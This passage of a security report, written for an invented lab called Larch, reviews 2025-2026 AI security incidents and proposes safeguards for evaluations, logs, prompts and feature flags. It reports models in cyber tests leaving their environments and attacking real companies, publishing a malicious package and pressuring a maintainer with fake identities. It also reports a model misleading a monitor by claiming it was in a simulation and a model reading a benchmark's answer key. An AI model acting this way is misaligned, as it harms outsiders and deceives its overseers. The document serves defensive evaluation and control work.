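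Many tests of hacking ability are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into another machine and find a hidden piece of text. The tester has told the model to attack and has removed some of the filters that would stop it. If the environment is connected to the internet and the model mistakes a real system for its target, it will be attacking someone who never agreed to take part.

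### The incidents at Irregular

Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its mistakes came to light because OpenAI disclosed an unrelated case on 21 July 2026, in which several OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found three incidents, all involving environments at Irregular, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic added a fourth incident in a September follow-up.

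| Claude model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour; used one security company's credentials to get into its systems |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real |
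| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 |

Anthropic had told the models in every case that they had no internet access. Irregular had also told them to attack a fictional company, not realising that the company's name matched a real domain. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks such names but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. Models from more than one lab attacked the real domain. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website in this way, then found and used credentials to operate it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also breached an outside company, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026). As with data vendors, one supplier's error affected several competing labs.

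It is still unclear why the connection was open. Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither company has said which came first. A lab should therefore test the configuration before each run, which should catch a misconfiguration, and put the agreed scope in writing to address misunderstandings.

### Who noticed, and when

Neither Irregular nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the open connection. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped its cyber tests that day and identified the first three incidents on Friday. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday, which is a long delay when another company's model has taken a company's credentials. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July.

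Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote during a run. The company found the January incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

The delay was partly because the incidents were so rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search went wrong, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each test. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and even a 10 percent sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

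Irregular's own account gives little detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that it omits the total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right, because the attacks hit different organisations, and each has its own damage to repair. The Record is less fair in saying that Irregular did not state whether it had notified those organisations, since Irregular wrote in its post that it made sure they knew.

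These cases only partly support the claim that breaches begin outside the weight stores. The breaches began in evaluation environments, but the victims were outsiders, and Anthropic says the environments had no access to its sensitive internal systems.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected its test environment to the internet so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no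 resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all runs within about an hour. Later that day the institute cut off every user's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But OpenAI says it did not hear from AISI until 3 August, six days later.

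AISI identified several causes. It had not told the models what they must not do online, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the permitted systems. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring on the exercise itself. AISI also admitted that it had accepted open internet access for weaker models and had not reconsidered that decision soon enough.

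Separating the test machines from AISI's other systems worked, since no model tried to break into those systems. But some models found and reused accounts and files that models in other runs had left on public websites, so runs that share the internet are not fully separate experiments.

### Protecting tasks and answer keys

An open connection can also invalidate the test. ComplexDiscovery describes how a US firm, Frontier Security, tested a model called Kimi with AISI's benchmark software, and the model read the answer key instead of solving the task. The environment blocked most of the web but allowed a site the firm needed for software packages, which also hosted the benchmark's answers. No outside party was harmed, but the score could not be used.

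The safest arrangement is to keep the answer key off every machine the model can reach. When a run ends, the tester copies the model's answer to a separate grading machine, which sends nothing back. The lab doesn't need the answer key, so the tester shouldn't share it.

Tasks are harder to keep from the lab, because requests to the model pass through the lab's servers. Larch could promise in writing not to train on those requests, to limit who can read them and to delete them on an agreed date. The tester can check for leaks by using some tasks only once and comparing the model's scores on those with its scores on reused tasks. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of 200 tasks that the tester has used for years, but only 60 percent of 50 new ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1 percent of the time, so the tester should suspect that the old tasks have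 leaked.

Test results need protection from people who might alter them to avoid embarrassment. As soon as a test ends, the tester can send Larch a digital fingerprint of the complete results and keep the original. If anyone at either organisation later edits a copy, its fingerprint will no longer match the one Larch received.

### A procedure for each test

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the practices it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These practices are a good starting point for Larch and its tester.

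**A written agreement should set the scope.** It should name the model version, the safeguards that Larch will turn off, the systems the model may attack, and any internet access and the reason for it. The model's instructions should set the same limits. Anthropic recommends phrasing these as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false. The tester should confirm that the task can be solved within those limits.

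Irregular proposes checking fictional names again before every run, since people register new domains constantly. Registering the domain would be simpler for the tester and would keep anyone else from owning it, but it wouldn't protect sites with similar names, one of which a model also visited during Irregular's tests.

**Isolation should be tested from inside the environment**, because people can misread the settings or change them later. Before each run, a small program inside the environment should try to contact a machine that Larch controls on the internet. If any message arrives, the run doesn't start. The tester should occasionally open the connection deliberately, with no model running, to confirm that the check detects it. At 30 seconds a run, checking 141,006 runs would take about 1,175 hours of machine time, less than 1 percent extra if the average run lasts an hour. The runs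 that went wrong at Irregular lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so the program should repeat the check during long runs.

**Each run should have its own credentials.** Anthropic wants testers to keep API keys outside the environment, where the model can't read them. A separate program can add the key to each request before it reaches the lab. Larch should issue a key that works for one model, has a spending limit and expires when the run ends. A spending limit would also have reduced METR's loss in March.

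**A named person should be in charge of alerts.** That person needs the authority to stop a run without asking anyone, and somebody has to cover nights and weekends. Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. This is a problem for software that looks for suspicious behaviour, but it is a much weaker objection in an environment that should be offline, where any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing.

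The monitor also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its actions. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. NIST, the US standards agency, found that AI reviewers of transcripts work best with concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. It expects evaluators to keep checking some transcripts by hand.

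**Fix the stop conditions and notice periods.** Larch's agreement might look like this:

| Event | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model contacts an address outside the agreed list | The monitor stops the run and alerts the person on duty | Immediately |
| The monitor fails, or the task proves unsolvable | The person on duty stops the run | 15 minutes |
| A model may have reached an outsider's system | The tester tells Larch | One hour |
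| Either side confirms which outsider it was | That side tells the outsider | The same day, including weekends |
| The fault could affect other labs' tests | The tester warns those labs without naming Larch | 24 hours |

Under these terms, OpenAI would have heard from AISI by 29 July instead of 3 August. The contract needs to permit the last line explicitly, because a tester that has promised each lab confidentiality may otherwise hesitate to warn the others. Irregular also suggests agreeing in advance how to share transcripts after an incident.

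### What tighter terms cost

Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Irregular has still cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access. AISI's rule seems better in the long term, since many tests need only a few downloads, which the tester can copy into the environment beforehand.

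Security work also takes time away from testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its work only around 1 October. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. A single 34-hour run takes nearly half of 72 hours, so a lab that wants careful checks has to send the model earlier.

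Some testers want much deeper access than they have now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a lab is using the model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this as a testing organisation, but its argument about timing is strong. If evaluators worked on the lab's machines, testing organisations would hold fewer copies of sensitive material. But more people would be inside the lab's network, and their accounts would need the same narrow permissions and expiry dates as those of other outsiders.

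The lab could also watch the testers work, which might make them less independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence even as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside testers. Government testers have a similar weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. If a lab can cancel access for vague security reasons, it could also use those reasons to end a test that was going badly.

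Larch can reduce this danger by tying every stop condition to an event that both sides can see in the logs, such as a connection to a forbidden address. The test should resume once the tester has fixed the fault. The tester should be free to publish its conclusions, and Larch should be able to remove only details such as keys, tasks and unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the Irregular incidents is generous in some respects, since METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. But the agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but this would be more reassuring if the agreement required it.

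Strict requirements could also drive out small testers that can't afford round-the-clock monitoring, leaving more of the work to a few firms that several labs share. Larch could avoid this by lending small testers an isolated environment that it maintains, while they keep the answer keys and their own copies of the results. The testers should still run the isolation check themselves, because Larch can misconfigure the environment too.

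## Protecting logs, usage data, stored prompts and feature flags

In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic could discover this only because it still had the transcripts. Old logs can reveal attacks that nobody noticed at the time, but they also contain whatever people typed to the model, which makes them a target for theft. The main danger to system prompts and feature flags is tampering.

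### The copies that one request leaves behind

Suppose Nadia, a programmer at a bank, asks the invented lab Larch's assistant why a payment program keeps failing. She pastes in 40 lines of code, one of which contains a database password. The model answers within seconds, but parts of her message may end up in several places:

| Copy | What it may hold | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversation | Everything she and the model wrote | Nadia, when she returns to it |
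| Application log | The time, her account and sometimes the full text | Engineers tracing a fault |
| Error report | Whatever data the program was handling when it failed | Engineers, often through an outside supplier |
| Analytics | Her account details and the pages and buttons she used | Product staff, often through an outside supplier |
| Support ticket | Her complaint, with the conversation pasted in | Support staff, sometimes at another firm |
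| Safety review | Messages that software marked as suspicious, and others from the same account | Staff looking for misuse |

These copies can last for very different times. Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page about Claude Code, gives these periods:

| Copy of a Claude Code session | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Business customer's session, on standard terms | 30 days |
| Consumer's session, if the consumer doesn't allow training on it | 30 days |
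| Consumer's session, if the consumer does allow it | 5 years |
| Conversation sent with the feedback command | 5 years |
| Conversation shared after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |
| Readable copy on the user's own computer | 30 days, unless the user changes the setting |

A bank that counts on 30-day deletion could therefore still have conversations in Anthropic's files years later if it leaves the feedback command on and its staff use it. If Larch receives the same amount of text every day, a thief would find about 60 times as much in a five-year store as in a 30-day one.

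Larch can find copies of prompts by using a marker, a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. A tester puts the marker in a message and, the next day, searches every log, dashboard and supplier account for it. A second search after the deletion date shows which copies were not deleted.

### Grok Build's uploads

In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab used a marker like this to test Grok Build, a coding assistant from xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). The researcher put the marker in a file and told the assistant not to open it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Grok Build uploaded the file anyway, along with the rest of the repository and its full history, to storage run by xAI. In a test on a 12-gigabyte repository, Grok Build sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gigabytes to the storage, roughly 27,800 times as much.

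A repository's history includes old versions of files, so it can contain passwords that developers have since deleted. When Grok Build read a settings file containing fake passwords, it also sent those unredacted. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads, because it controlled whether xAI could train on the data, not whether the data left the computer.

xAI stopped the uploads by 13 July, and Elon Musk promised that the company would delete everything users had uploaded. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was still unclear how many users the uploads had affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, and how customers could check that it was gone. Developers whose repositories held passwords may still have to replace them.

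The tests showed that xAI received and stored the code, but they did not show whether its staff read it or trained a model on it. They also suggest the collection was unnecessary, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload whole repositories when cereblab tested them.

### The Mixpanel breach

A breach at an analytics supplier can cause trouble even if the supplier holds much less than Grok Build collected. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure how developers used its API website. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. On 9 November, Mixpanel learned that an intruder had got into part of its systems and exported a data set, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public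 about the incident the next day.

The data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. It did not include conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or identity documents.

OpenAI's first notice described the people affected as API users, and Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reported that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected its notice to add that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else, so only the public description was wrong. This error is easy to make when a tool installed for one website also records people who use another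 product.

Mixpanel first warned OpenAI soon after finding the intruder, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI still waited more than two weeks for the file that showed whom the breach affected. A lab that keeps its own record of which details it sends to each supplier, and about whom, can warn everyone who might be affected before the supplier finishes investigating.

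OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its products, stopped using the company and began wider security reviews of its other vendors.

### How names and account numbers help phishing

The details in the Mixpanel data make it easier to impersonate the company that runs an account, though none of them lets a thief into the account. Suppose someone steals similar data about Larch's customers. Nadia receives an email that greets her by name, quotes her bank's account identifier and warns of a login from outside her usual city. She assumes only Larch knows the identifier, so she follows the link in the email and logs in to what looks like Larch's website. The fake site passes her password and the code from her phone to the real one within seconds. The criminal can now create an API key and run models at the bank's expense.

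Criminals can also use the data to choose targets, since everyone in it uses the website where developers manage their accounts. OpenAI warned its customers about phishing emails, said it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and recommended a second proof of identity at login. A hardware key is safer than a code because it doesn't work on a website with the wrong address.

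OpenAI did not advise customers to change their passwords or keys, which was reasonable because the intruder had taken neither. It also reported no sign that the breach affected anything outside Mixpanel's systems. On the public evidence, the breach was modest, but the exposed information could help someone start a more serious attack.

### DeepSeek's open log database

Leaked logs can do much more direct damage. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz began examining DeepSeek's public addresses and within minutes found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without logging in. Its more than one million log entries, dating back to 6 January, included users' conversations in readable form, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

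Keys often get into logs because a program records each request in full, including the key sent with it. Anyone who can read such a log can use those keys to get into the accounts they unlock. Visitors could also change DeepSeek's database, so an intruder might have erased evidence of the visit. Wiz thought the database might also have given access to files and passwords on the server, but chose not to test this. Wiz reported no sign that anyone else had found the database first.

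A 30-day deletion rule would not have helped DeepSeek, since the oldest log entries were less than a month old. The company needed to block outside connections and keep keys out of its logs.

Wiz concluded that the immediate security risks of AI come from the infrastructure around the models. Wiz has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security for such infrastructure, but the DeepSeek case supports it. DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models, so its users' conversations and its keys were more useful to a thief than the weights.

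### Sending less to suppliers and logs

Larch's product staff may want to know how many developers open the billing page, and they can count them without using names. Before Larch sends anything to an analytics supplier, its server can replace each account number with a code. The server makes the code by running the account number and a secret key through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that is impractical to reverse. The same account always gets the same code, so the supplier can still count repeat visits.

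Hashing an email address without a secret key gives much weaker protection, because a thief can hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Larch should also drop details it doesn't need, such as the city, which could identify someone who is the only customer in a small town. The data has to pass through Larch's server first, because a script in Nadia's browser that reports straight to the supplier may send details Larch meant to remove. Larch's support staff will no longer be able to find Nadia by name in the supplier's dashboard.

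Software can also remove secrets from text. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code blanks out known types of keys before uploading a conversation that a user shares after a survey, but uploads source code and other text unchanged. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that redacts personal details such as names and bank account numbers and that anyone can download and adapt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026).

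Filters miss some secrets, especially passwords that look like ordinary words. If 1 percent of 10 million messages contain a secret and the filter catches 99 percent of those, 1,000 secrets still reach the logs. Larch must therefore also limit who can read the logs. It should filter each entry before writing it, because removing a secret afterwards leaves the original in backups.

### How long to keep logs

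Deleting records early protects users but can leave investigators with nothing to examine. A 30-day limit would have destroyed the January transcripts long before Anthropic searched for them in August. When xAI learned in 2025 that an employee's key had been public for at least 59 days, it would have needed records going back at least that far to find out who had used it.

To investigate a stolen key, a lab usually needs to know which key someone used, when, from where and for which model, but not what the conversations said. Larch could keep access records with those details for a year and delete the text of conversations after 30 days. It can keep evaluation transcripts even longer because they contain no customers' messages, though they still need strong protection.

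Detecting misuse is the best argument for keeping customers' text. An attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, detecting this requires stored data, as does noticing that someone is using a customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, even for customers who had "zero data retention" agreements, under which a lab keeps no prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows it to keep the data longer for safety investigations or when the law requires it.

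Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms. OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August by promising zero data retention for its frontier models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and it was testing a system to find them, Private Safety Processing. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the logs themselves.

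| Approach | Where the text stays | Who handles a warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic | Anthropic, starting with automated systems | One intruder might reach many customers' text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | OpenAI doesn't keep it | OpenAI, which receives a narrow signal without the text | OpenAI may struggle to tell whether a warning is right |
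| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff | A customer that misuses the model reviews its own warnings |

The last two designs still carry risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the signal will be narrowly defined, but any system that connects separate requests has to store some information about them. Customers should ask what it keeps and for how long. Anthropic's automated monitoring also has to read the logs in its customers' accounts, so an intruder who took over the monitoring system might be able to read them too.

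Storing logs with the customer suits a bank whose identity Larch has checked and whose own security staff will act on warnings, but not an unknown account opened last week. Under this arrangement, the people behind the fraudulent accounts that copied Claude's answers would have held the only evidence against themselves. For new and unverified accounts, Larch should keep the text on its own systems for 30 days. When it starts an investigation, it can suspend deletion for the accounts involved, but each suspension needs a named owner and an end date so that the exceptions don't gradually become a permanent archive.

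### How prompts and flags reach users

A system prompt is ordinary text, which Larch might keep in a file in the code store or in a settings database. When Nadia sends a message, Larch's server fetches the current prompt, fills in details such as the date, and places it before her message. The model then reads both. If someone changes the stored prompt, new conversations will follow the changed instructions from then on, even though the weights haven't changed.

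A feature flag is usually a single entry in a table, with a name, a value and a rule about who gets it. To turn on a function for 5 percent of users, the flag service might convert each user's identifier into a number from 0 to 99 and choose everyone below 5. The app fetches its flags when it starts and periodically afterward. Changing a flag requires no new release because the app already contains the code for both settings. Code signing therefore offers no protection against flag changes, since the signed app stays the same.

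Some of these settings are safety measures. The June 2026 safety framework from xAI (2026) lists system prompts among its safeguards, alongside safety training and filters, because they instruct the model to follow the company's refusal policy. Anyone who can edit those prompts can weaken that safeguard, and anyone who can change a flag that controls a filter can turn the filter off.

In July, xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads by changing two flags on its server, while cereblab was still using the same version of the program. This protected users quickly, but anyone who controlled those flags could have restarted the uploads just as quickly. The Hacker News reported that a later version still contained the upload code. When xAI published the program's source code on 15 July, Willison found remnants of that code, including an upload function that now only returned an error. Larch should likewise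 remove the code for abandoned functions, so that a flag can't turn them back on.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI had to explain three harmful changes to the instructions of Grok, its chatbot:

| Date | What changed | How it got through |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Reviewers missed it |
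| 14 May | Someone directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic | The person got around the review process |
| 7 July | A software update added old instructions to the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network | The update was to code elsewhere in the system |

Users discovered the February change because xAI let them see the prompt. According to Fortune (2025), Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. He added, eWeek reported, that code reviewers had missed it. xAI reversed the change, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. He was only partly right. The open prompt did help outsiders find the change, but xAI's own checks should have found it first.

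After the May change, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical account of how the change got through, so outsiders can't verify that it was unauthorised. An intruder with the right stolen account might have been able to make the same change.

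The July change came less than eight weeks later. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI tested the bot's instructions and blamed those telling it not to fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. These instructions led Grok to join in when a thread contained hateful posts.

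By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness had never appeared among them. An incomplete record like this can mislead an investigator. Willison had earlier read the published prompts and guessed that different lines were to blame.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, because small changes to other companies' prompts don't make their models behave like Nazis. The instructions apparently set off the behaviour, but the model's training may also have contributed, since training determines how much instructions can change what a model does. A lab whose model is easily swayed by instructions needs especially strict control over its prompts.

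### Who runs the flags

Labs have published little about how they store their feature flags or who can change them. One exception is OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), which announced that OpenAI was buying Statsig, one of its suppliers. Statsig provides feature flags and runs experiments that compare versions of a product. OpenAI said Statsig would continue to operate independently and serve its other customers.

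The purchase gave OpenAI control of a service it already depended on, but it left Statsig's other customers dealing with a company OpenAI owned. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data usage* named Statsig as the service that received Claude Code's operational metrics, such as speed and patterns of use. The 2026 version says these metrics go to Anthropic and no longer mentions Statsig. The metrics did not include code or file paths, and neither version says that Statsig controlled Claude Code's flags. So there is no evidence that OpenAI learned anything from the metrics or could have changed the flags. But a lab should plan for a competitor to buy its flag supplier, much as Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI.

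Larch's contract should require the supplier to give notice before it changes owners, and Larch should keep a current copy of its flags so that it can move them quickly. Larch can also sign each set of flags before giving it to the supplier, so that its app rejects any setting that the supplier, or an intruder there, has altered. Each set also needs a version number so that the app can reject an old set, which someone could otherwise send it, that Larch signed when a safeguard was still off.

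### Approving changes and recording them

A second person should approve every change to a prompt or flag that affects the public. LiteLLM's October release showed that one intruder can hold two engineers' tokens, so each approval should require the approver to touch their hardware key. In an emergency, one person should be able to restore the last approved version or turn off a faulty function at any hour without a second approval, as long as the function isn't a safeguard.

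Larch also has to check that its servers use the prompts the reviewers approved. It can keep a list of the approved prompts' digital fingerprints and have each server refuse any prompt whose fingerprint isn't on it. This could have stopped the May change to Grok, if the person who made it couldn't also edit the list. It could have stopped the July change only if the server checked the finished prompt, because the old instructions came from another part of the code. Finished prompts contain details that vary, such as the user's name, so the server should leave these out when calculating the fingerprint.

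A reliable history helps investigators find out who changed what. Suppose each entry in Larch's record includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 56, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 57. To hide the edit, the person would have to rewrite entry 57 and every entry after it. Larch can detect even that by copying the newest fingerprint every hour to a system that the flag administrators can't change. These checks can reveal tampering with the history, but not whether a change was a good idea.

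Honest people who follow good procedures also make harmful changes. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

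Small drops in a model's performance are hard to detect. If a model normally solves 80 percent of tasks, Larch would need to run about 1,400 tasks on each version to clearly distinguish a drop of three percentage points from chance. With 200 tasks, it could easily miss a drop of that size. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

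Gradual release limits the damage from problems that tests miss. If the July change to Grok had reached 1 percent of users for 16 hours, it would have affected about as many conversations as a full release does in ten minutes. But the lab may take longer to notice a problem when fewer users are there to complain. Anthropic had a related problem that spring, when three changes affected different groups of users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline. The history should therefore record which users had which version, and when.

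### Rehearsing a reversal

Larch should practise undoing a change before it has to undo one under pressure. Once a month, someone who didn't write the current prompt should restore the previous one for a small group of test accounts, while a tester measures how long every server and app takes to switch. Servers may switch within seconds, but a phone that rarely checks for new flags may take hours. Anthropic removed its length limit in a software release, so users who hadn't updated probably still had it.

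The tester should also disconnect the flag service and confirm that Larch's safeguards stay on. If an app treats a missing answer as "off", an intruder could disable a filter by blocking the connection. Larch should also limit how far back changes can be reversed, since an old prompt may lack a rule added after an incident.

### Publishing prompts or keeping them secret

Babuschkin argued that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. Users found the February change by reading the prompt, which supports his argument. Publishing prompts also lets outsiders judge a fix. Later in July 2025 xAI fixed two other faults in Grok, one of which led it to search for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison could quote the new instructions because xAI had posted the exact changes on GitHub.

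Keeping prompts and feature flags secret has some advantages. A published prompt can help people look for gaps in a model's rules, and prompts and flags can reveal products a lab hasn't announced, as the Claude Code leak did. But users can often get a model to repeat its prompt, so a lab probably can't rely on keeping it secret. It should enforce its most important limits with filters and permissions that still work when everyone knows the prompt.

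Larch should publish the prompts of its public products without references to unreleased functions, ideally by keeping those references in a separate file until launch. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because its manual process had left gaps. Larch should publish the finished text for an invented user, including anything that other parts of the code add. Readers would still have to trust that Larch's servers use the same text, but an outside auditor could compare fingerprints of the published and live versions. Few outsiders could make sense of thousands of short-lived feature flags, so Larch could instead publish a notice whenever it turns off a safeguard for the public, with the date and the reason.

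## Deciding what to secure first: what the record of incidents shows

Larch now has a long list of repairs to make, from pinning packages to setting up separate forum accounts, and too few people to make them all at once. The public incidents of 2025 and 2026 give some guidance on where to start. They are also the best available test of the claim that breaches begin with assets other than model weights.

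### The incidents side by side

The table below lists cases in which an outsider, or an insider acting without permission, reached a lab's non-weight assets or easily could have. It leaves out product flaws that researchers reported before anyone is known to have exploited them, and accusations that vendors have made against each other in court. A publishing error means someone made a file, key or function public by mistake. Both times are measured from the start of the exposure or intrusion. The first ends when the lab or its vendor learned of it, and the second ends when the public did.

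Two of the entries are thinly sourced. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models briefly appeared in a Codex menu, and that some developers tried GPT-5.5 before it disappeared. Rankiteo, an automated listing of security incidents, records that OpenAI dismissed three employees for sharing sensitive information with an outside evaluation group.

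| Incident | Start | Asset reached | Responsible | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | Weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's log database, January 2025 | Publishing error | Conversations, keys | Error | Under a month | Under a month | No |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Publishing error | Source code | Error | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| xAI employee's key, March 2025 | Publishing error | Unreleased models | Error | At least 59 days | At least 60 days | No |
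| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Insider | System prompt | Insider | Unknown | Days | No |
| Scale AI's documents, 2025 | Vendor | Training instructions | Error | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Government employee's xAI key, July 2025 | Publishing error | Access to 52 models | Error | Days | Days | No |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Vendor | Analytics data | Attacker | About a day | 18 days | No |
| Copying of Claude by three companies, announced February 2026 | Login (false accounts) | Claude's answers | Attackers, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | No |
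| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | Publishing error | Plans for a model | Error | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Dependency, at a vendor | Contractors' files | Attacker | About 8 days at most | About 8 days | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Publishing error | Source code | Error | Hours | Hours | No |
| axios at OpenAI, March 2026 | Dependency | Signing certificate, probably not taken | Attacker | 10 days at most | 10 days | No |
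| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Vendor | Restricted model | Attacker | 14 days at most | 14 days | No |
| Copying of Claude, April to June 2026 | Login (false accounts) | Claude's answers | Attackers, according to Anthropic | 49 days at most | Over 49 days | No |
| Codex menu, 2026 | Publishing error | Unreleased models | Error | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | Dependency | Credentials | Attacker | 2 days at most | 2 days | No |
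| Mistral's package, May 2026 | Dependency, probably | Published software | Attacker | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's forum, July 2026 | Login | Code store | Researchers | Hours | About 8 weeks | No |
| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Insider | Internal information | Insiders | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, from January 2026 | Test environment | Outsiders' systems | Models, after an error | Up to 7 months | Up to 8 months | No |
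| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test environment | Outsider's systems | Models | 7 days | 7 days | No |
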